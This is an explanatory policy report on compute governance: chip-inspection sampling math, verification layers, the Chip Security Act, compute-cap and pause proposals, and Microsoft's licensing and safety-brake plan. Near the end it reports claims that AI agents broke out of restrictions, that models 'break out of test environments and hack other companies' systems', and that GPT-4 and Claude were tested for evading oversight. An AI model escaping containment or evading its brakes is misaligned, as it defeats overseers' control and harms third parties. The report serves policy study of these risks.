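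In this example, an owner has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day, and saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days.

chips needed for the run: 9.9 × 10^24 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) ≈ 3,820

share of the owner's chips: 3,820 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent

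chance that a chip saved a snapshot: 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95 per cent

q: 0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 3.6 per cent

inspections per 30 days: ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.036) ≈ 62

inspections per year: about 760

The paper's table lists 771, which is the number the formula gives if the run lasts a year on about 314 chips and inspectors still come every 30 days. The two results are close because a cheat who uses fewer chips has to run them for longer, which gives inspectors more chances to detect the run. Shavit calculates that stretching a run this way improves the odds of escaping by less than 5 per cent.

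At these settings, as a rule of thumb, inspectors need about 2.4 inspections a year for every run of the relevant size that the owner's chips could complete in a year at full speed. The 100,000 H100s could complete about 320 runs of 10^25 operations in that time. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, would require some 24,000 inspections a year, while a run of 1.3 × 10^26 would require only 60. Sampling is therefore practical for the largest runs but quickly becomes impractical as runs get smaller.

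The formula assumes that chips run at peak speed. In practice they run slower, so a real run occupies more of them and is easier to find. But the 90 per cent figure applies only to runs that reach at least twice H. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped there, and a run that barely exceeds the limit leaves almost no time to take one afterwards. To catch runs at the limit itself, inspectors would have to set H to half the limit, which would double their work.

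Several companies could also pool their chips for one forbidden training run, each contributing a share too small to attract notice. Shavit would address this by treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take roughly 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

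Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but it is probably too low a figure now. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026. As a rough estimate, if half of that went on chips at $40,000 each, those companies alone would add more than nine million chips in a year. With 30 million chips of the speed Shavit assumed, enforcing the same limit of 10^25 operations would take about 700 inspectors. A limit of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 run, would take about 180. A fixed limit therefore requires more inspectors as the world's computing capacity grows, but a limit that rises with the largest runs need not, provided that those runs grow as fast as capacity does.

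### What the scheme would miss

Shavit concedes that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many of them without the necessary security features. Governments might be unable to upgrade or even find these chips. A training run small enough to fit on all of them combined could therefore escape detection. Older chips matter less as faster ones appear, but the unmonitored stock grows as long as manufacturers sell chips without the logging function.

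The scheme does not cover small-scale training, including most fine-tuning of existing models. Shavit accepts that small models can do serious harm and gives the example of image recognition for terrorist drones. The scheme also excludes consumer graphics cards. In 2023 these were a poor substitute for data-center chips because they exchanged data with other chips much more slowly, at 64 gigabytes per second for an Nvidia RTX 4090 compared with 900 for an H100. But several research groups were already working on training over slow connections.

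Shavit acknowledges that chip inspections can't do much about copies of a forbidden model once it exists. The scheme would help identify who trained the model, but perhaps weeks after the run had ended, unless inspectors set their limit low enough to catch the run halfway through.

The most damaging concession is that Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell neural network training from other scientific work done on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Until somebody finds one, some chips must be exempt from logging, and the scheme can cover only the chips that an owner agrees to have monitored. The sampling formula, however, assumes that C includes every chip the owner has. An owner with a large exempt "climate" cluster could train a forbidden model there and pass every inspection elsewhere. Shavit hoped that governments could persuade owners to open a growing share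 of their chips to monitoring over time.

### Verification without trusting the chip

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for states that might one day want to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The group, led from the research institute RAND, drew on existing studies and 18 expert interviews. It divided verification into two tasks for inspectors, checking that a state's declared uses of computing power are what it claims and checking that it has no undeclared uses.

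The report describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence. Only one consists of security features inside the chip, like Shavit's firmware. These features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they require every party to trust the chip's supplier. China, for instance, would have to believe that an American company had not built in a secret exception for American laboratories.

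Two other layers use devices outside the chip, which both sides could examine beforehand. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange during training and compare it with the declared work. Sensors such as power meters would help inspectors estimate a data centre's total computing and check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. These devices could work with chips already in use, which would reduce the problem of old hardware that Shavit had conceded. However, the strongest network taps would need redesigned equipment around the chips, and the sensors would probably need trusted clusters for the analysis.

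The remaining layers rely on people. States could protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence services. None of this requires new technology, and a secret project using thousands of chips for months needs many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

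The report is optimistic about what states could eventually build, but it warns that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. One of its open problems is how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial rerun of training, the forgery problem Shavit left unsolved. The report also distinguishes checking compliance with a rule from choosing a good rule. Inspectors may be able to prove that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, but that would not show that the limit makes anyone safer.

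### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Meanwhile, US lawmakers took up the simpler question of whether an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be. Smuggling had made this urgent. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cited a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion in restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is about 25,000 chips, more than the 16,000 that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

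The main technical proposal is "ping-based" location verification. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most about 150 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports such checks, says that they are accurate to about 50 miles and can be added with a software update. That is accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not to identify which of two neighbouring data centres a chip is in.

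Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

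In June Huizenga offered a version of the act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Ping-based checks would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits or regular statements from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. The department could vary the method by region and buyer. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

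Such a record would be a partial version of Shavit's chip directory. It would leave out chips inside the United States, where much of the largest training takes place, and the act has no equivalent of the weight snapshots. A chip in an approved data centre would pass a location check whatever model it was training. The planned effort is also much smaller. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require the equivalent of ten extra full-time staff at the Commerce Department, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031, for work such as writing rules, processing licences and finding unlicensed exporters. Exporters and their customers would have to do most of the checking.

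Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, criticises the act in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* for calling for "periodic" audits without saying that they must be random or unannounced. The 90 per cent in Shavit's example depends on the owner not knowing which chips the inspectors will pick. A smuggler who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, so counting more chips that day adds little. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long for a technology that changes so quickly. The Commerce Department could fix both problems in its regulations.

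In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarised the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection of a private talk. One of Nvidia's own products gives his account some support. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool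 could indicate which country the chips were in.

By 9 December 2026 the act was part of the House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. It was not yet law, and a year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had led successful lobbying to remove another chip export measure from the same annual bill. This time the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved the chip provisions, and lawmakers from both parties had just questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China.

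### The case against controls built into chips

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia's public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. The objection is that whatever gives a government access to a chip may also give access to a hacker or a hostile state, and would do so on every chip of the same design.

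The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applies this argument to the Chip Security Act. It fears that officials could use the act to demand much more than location checks, and points to two January 2024 reports. RAND described expiring licences and limits on communication between chips, much like those that Sastry and colleagues discuss. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed similar mechanisms that, by the centre's account, would also make users report data about their processing to the manufacturer.

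The Action Fund replies that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which overstates the June text. Under that text, nothing in the act may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same wording covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The clause means that the act doesn't oblige the department to impose a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid one, and it leaves the department's other export control powers untouched. The department could also demand "enhanced" mechanisms after a further study, which would have to examine whether each method introduces new vulnerabilities. The department would have to give priority to reducing security risks.

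The security objection is more serious for some mechanisms than for others. Software that answers a timing signal does not let the server change anything on the chip, so a flaw in it should do limited damage if the designers keep it separate from everything else. A licence that can expire is more dangerous, because anyone who gains control of the licensing system can stop the chips. Shavit's firmware would not switch anything off, but it would read the memory that holds a developer's most valuable secret. Shavit answered that AI companies need most of the same protections anyway to prevent the theft of their models. The paper also recommends publishing the designs of the chip's core security components so that outsiders can look for backdoors.

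The surveillance objection concerns what the authorities would do with a system that works as intended. Because of this objection, Shavit limited the scheme to data-centre chips and large training runs. Using hardware to police every harmful use of AI would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The Chip Security Act would similarly exempt chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for AI data centres.

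The Center for AI Safety Action Fund maintains, in discussing the act, that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The checks do protect the content of customers' work, because a response time contains no information about their models or data. But the Commerce Department could combine the results with its record of users to learn which foreign organisations hold advanced American chips and roughly where those chips are. Foreign governments may well regard that as intelligence gathering.

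Supporters answer that buyers get something in return. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, says that security mechanisms could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. Shavit made the same case to chipmakers in 2023, suggesting that reliable monitoring might let them resume sales to markets that governments had closed. Whether buyers see this as a good bargain depends partly on who controls the monitoring. Shavit wanted an international consortium to keep the chip directory, and Baker and colleagues suggest that where a verification system can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve any action. Under the Chip Security Act, a single U.S. department would choose the mechanisms, hold the record and punish violations.

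## Compute caps: proposals to limit the largest training runs

Shavit designed a way to check that AI developers were following a rule on training, and left the choice of rule to governments. Between March and October 2023, other people proposed rules. Some proposals would have stopped training runs above a certain size, for six months or indefinitely. Others would have allowed the largest runs under inspection, or used chip sales to impose conditions. Only some were compute caps in the strict sense, which limit the number of operations anyone may use to train a model.

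### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

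The restriction was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. It also restates the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", which differs from the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" because a smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one.

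Neither version gave a compute figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. In April the institute cited an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 took about 7,000 per cent more compute than GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the estimate for GPT-4 is roughly 2 × 10^25. Other laboratories trying to obey a compute limit would have had to rely on outside estimates like this one.

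*Policymaking in the Pause*, published by the Future of Life Institute in April 2023, sets out what governments should do whether or not the laboratories paused. Anyone seeking a large amount of specialised computing power would first have to complete a risk assessment, including a plan for reducing the risks. Governments would monitor how data centres used their compute. Chip firmware would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs, an idea for which the paper cites Shavit. Big hardware suppliers and cloud companies would have to check their customers. The institute pointed out that the 2022 export controls required licences only for certain destinations, so they did not reveal large clusters inside the United States. The paper sets no maximum size for a training run.

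### A ceiling that falls

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he argued that building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like current conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wrote that learning to do it safely could easily take thirty years, and that humanity could not learn from a failed first attempt because it would not survive one.

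Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down all large clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone could use to train an AI. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling, but he wanted governments to lower it over the years, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. To keep that capability out of reach, a ceiling that starts at C operations must fall after t years to:

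C × 2^(−t)

A ceiling of 10^25 operations would then have to fall to about 10^22 after ten years. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak could perform that many in under ten months. Shavit's sampling method would need ten times as many inspections of the same chips for each tenfold cut in the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling keeps up with better algorithms, but a rule that began with giant clusters would eventually have to cover individual chips, including those in people's homes.

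### Inspection and conditions of sale

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published on 22 May 2023, proposes an international authority modelled on the IAEA. It would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deploy them. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make it law. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licence or audit.

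A project that crossed this threshold would face inspection and could continue if it passed. The same post also suggests something closer to a cap, an agreement among the leading developers to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Unlike Yudkowsky's limit, which would fall over time, this one would rise. The developers would also need to agree on a unit of capability. In an earlier statement, which the pause letter quotes, OpenAI had instead suggested limiting the growth of compute, which is much easier to measure.

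OpenAI opposed trying to stop the development of superintelligence (AI dramatically more capable than people) altogether. Its leaders thought the potential gains were enormous. Because building it gets cheaper every year and more groups are trying, they also thought that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. They had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, though Yudkowsky also argues from falling costs when he proposes a compute ceiling that falls over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) developed the inspection model further, with an international agency that would monitor and harmonise national rules tied to compute.

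Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, proposed using the United States' existing leverage over chip sales. In September 2023 he told the Financial Times that Washington should let Nvidia sell its chips only to buyers who accept safety standards. These should include, at a minimum, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies, including his own, had made to the White House in July, on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights from theft.

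A buyer who accepted Suleyman's condition could train a model of any size. A developer that broke its promises would keep the chips it already had but fall behind once it could no longer buy newer ones. Someone would still have to check how buyers used their chips, and a violator could try to buy through an intermediary.

### A global cap and a single developer

Miotti and Wasil (2023), who both worked for the campaign group Control AI, argued in *Taking control* in October that voluntary commitments were an inadequate response to the risk of extinction. They proposed a global cap on the compute used to train any AI system, a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI under democratic oversight, and a requirement that developers show that risks are acceptably low before critical experiments. In a companion paper, they drafted a treaty that would ban systems above an agreed compute threshold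 and start negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban.

Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis described the consortium in a separate paper that month. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Member states would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI for specific tasks.

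A single developer would have no competitors to race against, so it could take as long as it needed to work on safety. It would also hold more power than any AI company does now, and thieves would have a single target. Governments would have to trust each other enough to run it together, and the consortium paper sets aside whether that is politically feasible.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it, and how | Change over time |
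|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Laboratories themselves, or governments through a moratorium | Ends after six months or more |
| Future of Life Institute, policy paper | Access to large amounts of compute without a risk assessment | National governments, by withholding access | No cap |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | All large training runs and large clusters | Allied states, by airstrike if necessary | Ceiling falls |
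| OpenAI | Projects above a capability or compute threshold | An international authority, through audits and limits on deployment | Optional yearly limit on growth |
| Suleyman | Chip purchases by anyone who rejects safety standards | The US government, by blocking sales | No cap |
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above an agreed amount of compute | Member states and a new international agency | Members set the level |

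### The argument for a cap

Supporters of a cap rarely set out their reasoning step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Developers may soon be able to build AI systems that could kill or disempower humanity.
2. Nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and safety research is advancing more slowly than AI capabilities.
3. Systems trained with more compute are generally more capable, and nobody can predict the size at which they become dangerous.
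4. Governments can detect large training runs and stop them.
5. Stopping them would do less harm than letting them continue.

Governments should therefore limit the size of training runs until safety research has caught up.

The third premise explains why the limit applies to training. If a laboratory could cross the line without noticing, as Yudkowsky feared, testing the finished model might be too late. The fourth premise depends on large runs needing large clusters. OpenAI in effect rejected it for the long term, since falling costs will eventually let many more people do dangerous training. This objection applies to an indefinite ban, unless enforcement improves as fast as the technology spreads, but not to a pause of a few years.

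Most objections concern the fifth premise. One is that a pause would create a stock of unused chips, often called a compute overhang, because manufacturers would keep making chips that nobody could use for the largest runs. When the pause ended, developers could jump straight to a far larger model, without the intermediate models that would have given some warning.

The size of the jump depends on what companies buy during the pause. At the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues reported, a two-year pause would skip four doublings, and developers that had kept buying at the old pace could make a sixteenfold jump. Companies that kept their budgets constant could make only about a twofold jump, because computing power per dollar grows much more slowly. A company that cannot train larger models has less reason to expand its clusters, although it would still want chips to run the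 models it has.

Governments could also lift the limit in steps, or restrict the clusters themselves, as Yudkowsky proposed. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a long pause that ends all at once, but a weak one against a six-month pause. The objection is harder to answer for algorithms, since researchers could keep improving them in small experiments and then apply several years of improvements to the first large run.

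A second objection is that countries outside the agreement would gain. *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues against a moratorium partly because China is not slowing down. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can own a technology that kills everyone, so a country that builds it first would gain nothing. This would persuade only a government that shares his view of the danger, since one that doubts it would see a chance to take the lead while its rivals paused.

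Export controls could keep chips from such a government, but a low cap makes this difficult. About 25,000 chips as fast as the H100, roughly the number that smugglers may have moved into China in three months of 2025, could perform 10^25 operations in 12 days. A country that adopts a cap alone can therefore do little more than give up its own lead. The objection is much weaker against an agreement that includes the United States and China, since few other countries could quickly replace them.

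Enforcement could also start a war. In notes added to the TIME article on 31 March, Yudkowsky denied proposing nuclear strikes. He meant that allies should destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this in advance so that nobody miscalculated. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. In the forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The reply is convincing, because we can't infer from either case how China or Russia would respond.

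A critic in the same *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* thread thought the plan made sense for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 99 per cent, and was "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20 per cent. The comparison needs more than that one number. On a simple calculation of expected losses, a strike is worth its risk only if:

a × A > n × N

- a is the amount by which the strike lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe.
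- A is the loss from such a catastrophe.
- n is the amount by which the strike raises the probability of nuclear war.
- N is the loss from nuclear war.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent could still accept some risk of war if a strike on a data centre removed most of that chance. But the strike may remove very little of it if other data centres remain, or if the one destroyed would never have produced a dangerous system. Even someone nearly certain of catastrophe therefore needs a reason to think that a particular strike would prevent it.

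The remaining drawback of a cap is that it delays the benefits of larger models. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from a technology policy think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower living costs. People who would have benefited from a treatment are worse off if it arrives five years late. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2023 that society could enjoy a long "AI summer" using the systems it already had. A temporary limit only postpones the benefits of larger models, so it is justified if the first two premises are even moderately likely. A permanent limit gives up those benefits and needs much stronger evidence.

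### From capping compute to banning superintelligence

No pause followed the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), published on 30 May, reports "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". A year later, Meta's largest Llama 3 run used nearly twice the estimated compute of GPT-4. In 2025 the institute published a new statement, which has more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The statement defines superintelligence by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold.

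US lawmakers first targeted hardware in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. The bill's findings quote the 2023 pause letter (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*). According to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries and organisations without laws that protect people from AI risks. This restriction resembles Suleyman's condition, except that a buyer's own promises would not be enough.

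Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites recent cases of AI agents breaking out of their restrictions and accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of ignoring their promises to halt development if it became unsafe.

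The act uses both kinds of trigger, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The permanent ban depends on capability and covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The temporary pause depends on compute and covers work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies building or selling such systems would then need a charter from the department.

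About 3,200 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak could perform 10^25 operations in three months, at a cost of about $14 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. The pause would therefore affect developers well beyond the handful of companies at the frontier. The threshold is fixed, at least until the department sets its rules, so better algorithms would gradually let developers train more capable models without crossing it.

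By its sponsors' own description of current AI, the bill's capability trigger would already cover models in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A regulator might read "automate" more narrowly, but a company facing criminal penalties for reckless violations could not count on that.

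*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The act would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Until such agreements exist, the ban would bind only the United States. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes the act because the ban is permanent and unilateral.

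Treaty drafts have stayed closer to the compute caps of 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from MIRI for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and track AI chips to verify both limits. People could keep using current AI applications, but the cap on new training runs would be less than a thirtieth of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms could otherwise defeat the limit on compute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, advises governments against merely preparing for a possible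 shutdown, arguing that waiting may not make the danger clearer.

No government has adopted either draft, and the Sanders–Casar act has not become law. In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought the bill might attract Republican votes. Reason notes that the September act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

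## Licensing models and data centres: the proposals of May to September 2023

Under a licensing system, developers can carry out the largest training runs, which a compute cap would forbid, if they get a licence first and keep to its conditions. The agency that grants the licence can revoke it. In 2023, two of the most prominent calls for licensing came from OpenAI and Microsoft, which would both have had to apply for licences.

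On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. Developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto outside computers, and submit to audits by independent experts.

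When a senator asked where the licensing threshold should be, Altman said a limit on training compute would be easiest, but the agency would have to adjust it and might have to lower it as algorithms improved. He preferred a limit based on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent, but admitted that this would be harder to write. Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, supported an agency, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

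### Microsoft's two licences

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed Altman's proposal nine days later in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* and worked it out in much more detail. At the launch in Washington, he said that "AI will require a license", GeekWire reported.

The blueprint divides AI into layers and gives each its own rules. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's software for judging mortgage requests. Smith thought existing law could deal with most applications, since a bank may not discriminate by race whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The models are the next layer down, followed by the data centres. He wanted new law for these two layers and a new agency to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them.

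To get and keep a licence, a model's developer would have to:

- notify the agency before a large training run;
- carry out a comprehensive risk assessment, looking for dangerous or unexpected abilities;
- have its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints along the way;
- restrict the release according to the risk that remained;
- monitor the model afterwards.

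The operator of a data centre would have to satisfy the agency about its cybersecurity, physical security and safety design. Smith then suggested several continuing duties:

- protecting the models from attack, and sharing intelligence about threats with developers and the agency;
- checking who is using a model in sensitive cases;
- reporting any use of compute large enough to be a major training run;
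- helping to enforce export controls;
- keeping the power to intervene in AI systems that run critical infrastructure.

The developer's notice and the operator's report would cover the same training run, so the agency could check one against the other. If an operator reported that a customer had kept ten thousand chips busy for three months, and no developer had given notice, the agency would know which customer to ask. This check would work only if the developer and the operator were different companies. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's data centre in Iowa, so the agency would have heard from both companies. Google trains its models on its own chips and would have sent both the notice and the report itself.

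The blueprint is inconsistent about which data centres need a licence. In the main text, Smith proposes licences for data centres used for "the testing or deployment" of highly capable models, but the licence in a diagram covers "training and deployment". A rule limited to testing and deployment would not cover sites used only for training, which takes the largest installations, such as the Iowa machine with more than 10,000 GPUs. Microsoft probably meant to include training, since Smith elsewhere describes the data centres where developers build these models as an effective control point.

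### Safety brakes

The power to intervene comes from a separate proposal, which covers AI that controls power grids, water systems, traffic and similar infrastructure. Smith compared this power to the brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting the cable of his own lift. The government would decide which systems are risky enough to need a brake. Smith suggested starting with those that act at least partly on their own, affect large networks or physical equipment, and could cause large-scale harm, which would exclude an AI office assistant at a power company.

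Developers would build an off switch into each system, and operators would test it regularly. The systems would also be allowed to run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could intervene if the off switch failed. A power company could get a licence for its own data centre, so it would not have to rent one from Microsoft.

If a data-centre operator cuts off the software that balances a power grid, somebody else has to start balancing it at once, whereas passengers in a lift are safe when its brake stops it. How well the second brake works therefore depends on the staff and manual controls that the power company keeps ready, and a licence for the data centre would not ensure that the company keeps any.

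Smith also considered whether an AI system might work around its brakes. He answered that outside experts had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight and had found that neither could. He expected that this would need continual retesting. By November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs was complaining that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A brake outside the model, operated by a different company, is more useful against such a system than one built into the model's software, though an AI that can hack other companies might hack the operator too.

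### Know your cloud, your customer and your content

Banks must verify who their customers are, judge how risky they are, and watch their transactions for signs of money laundering. Smith extended this "know your customer" rule to AI and called the result KY3C.

"Know your cloud" would require developers to deploy powerful models only in licensed data centres. "Know your customer" would apply in sensitive cases to whichever company deals directly with the customer, whether the model developer, the application maker or the cloud operator. Under "know your content", the public would see labels on AI-generated video, audio and images.

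The labels are unrelated to controlling compute. The other two duties depend on each other, because an agency that licenses data centres can require their operators to check customers, and can ask those operators whether a customer has a licence for the model it is training. Smith did not specify who should collect which data. Later that year, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim designed detailed checks of this kind for cloud companies.

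Restricting highly capable models to licensed data centres would prevent their developers from publishing the weights, since published copies can run anywhere. Smith did not spell out this consequence. Developers could still publish the weights of models below the threshold, so the choice of threshold would determine which models could be open.

### Which models would need a licence

Smith wanted the licence to cover a small number of frontier models. He called training compute a "tractable proxy" for a model's capabilities, but an imperfect one. He thought it was unlikely to last, because better algorithms and new designs would get more out of the same compute. He still proposed to start with a compute threshold and replace it with a test of capabilities "in short order".

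Replacing the compute threshold with a capability threshold would be hard because a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. If a capability test replaced compute completely, nothing would trigger the first duty in Smith's proposal, which is to notify the agency before a large run. The agency would have to either keep a compute threshold for training notices and use capability tests for release decisions, or rely on the developer's forecast of its model's capabilities.

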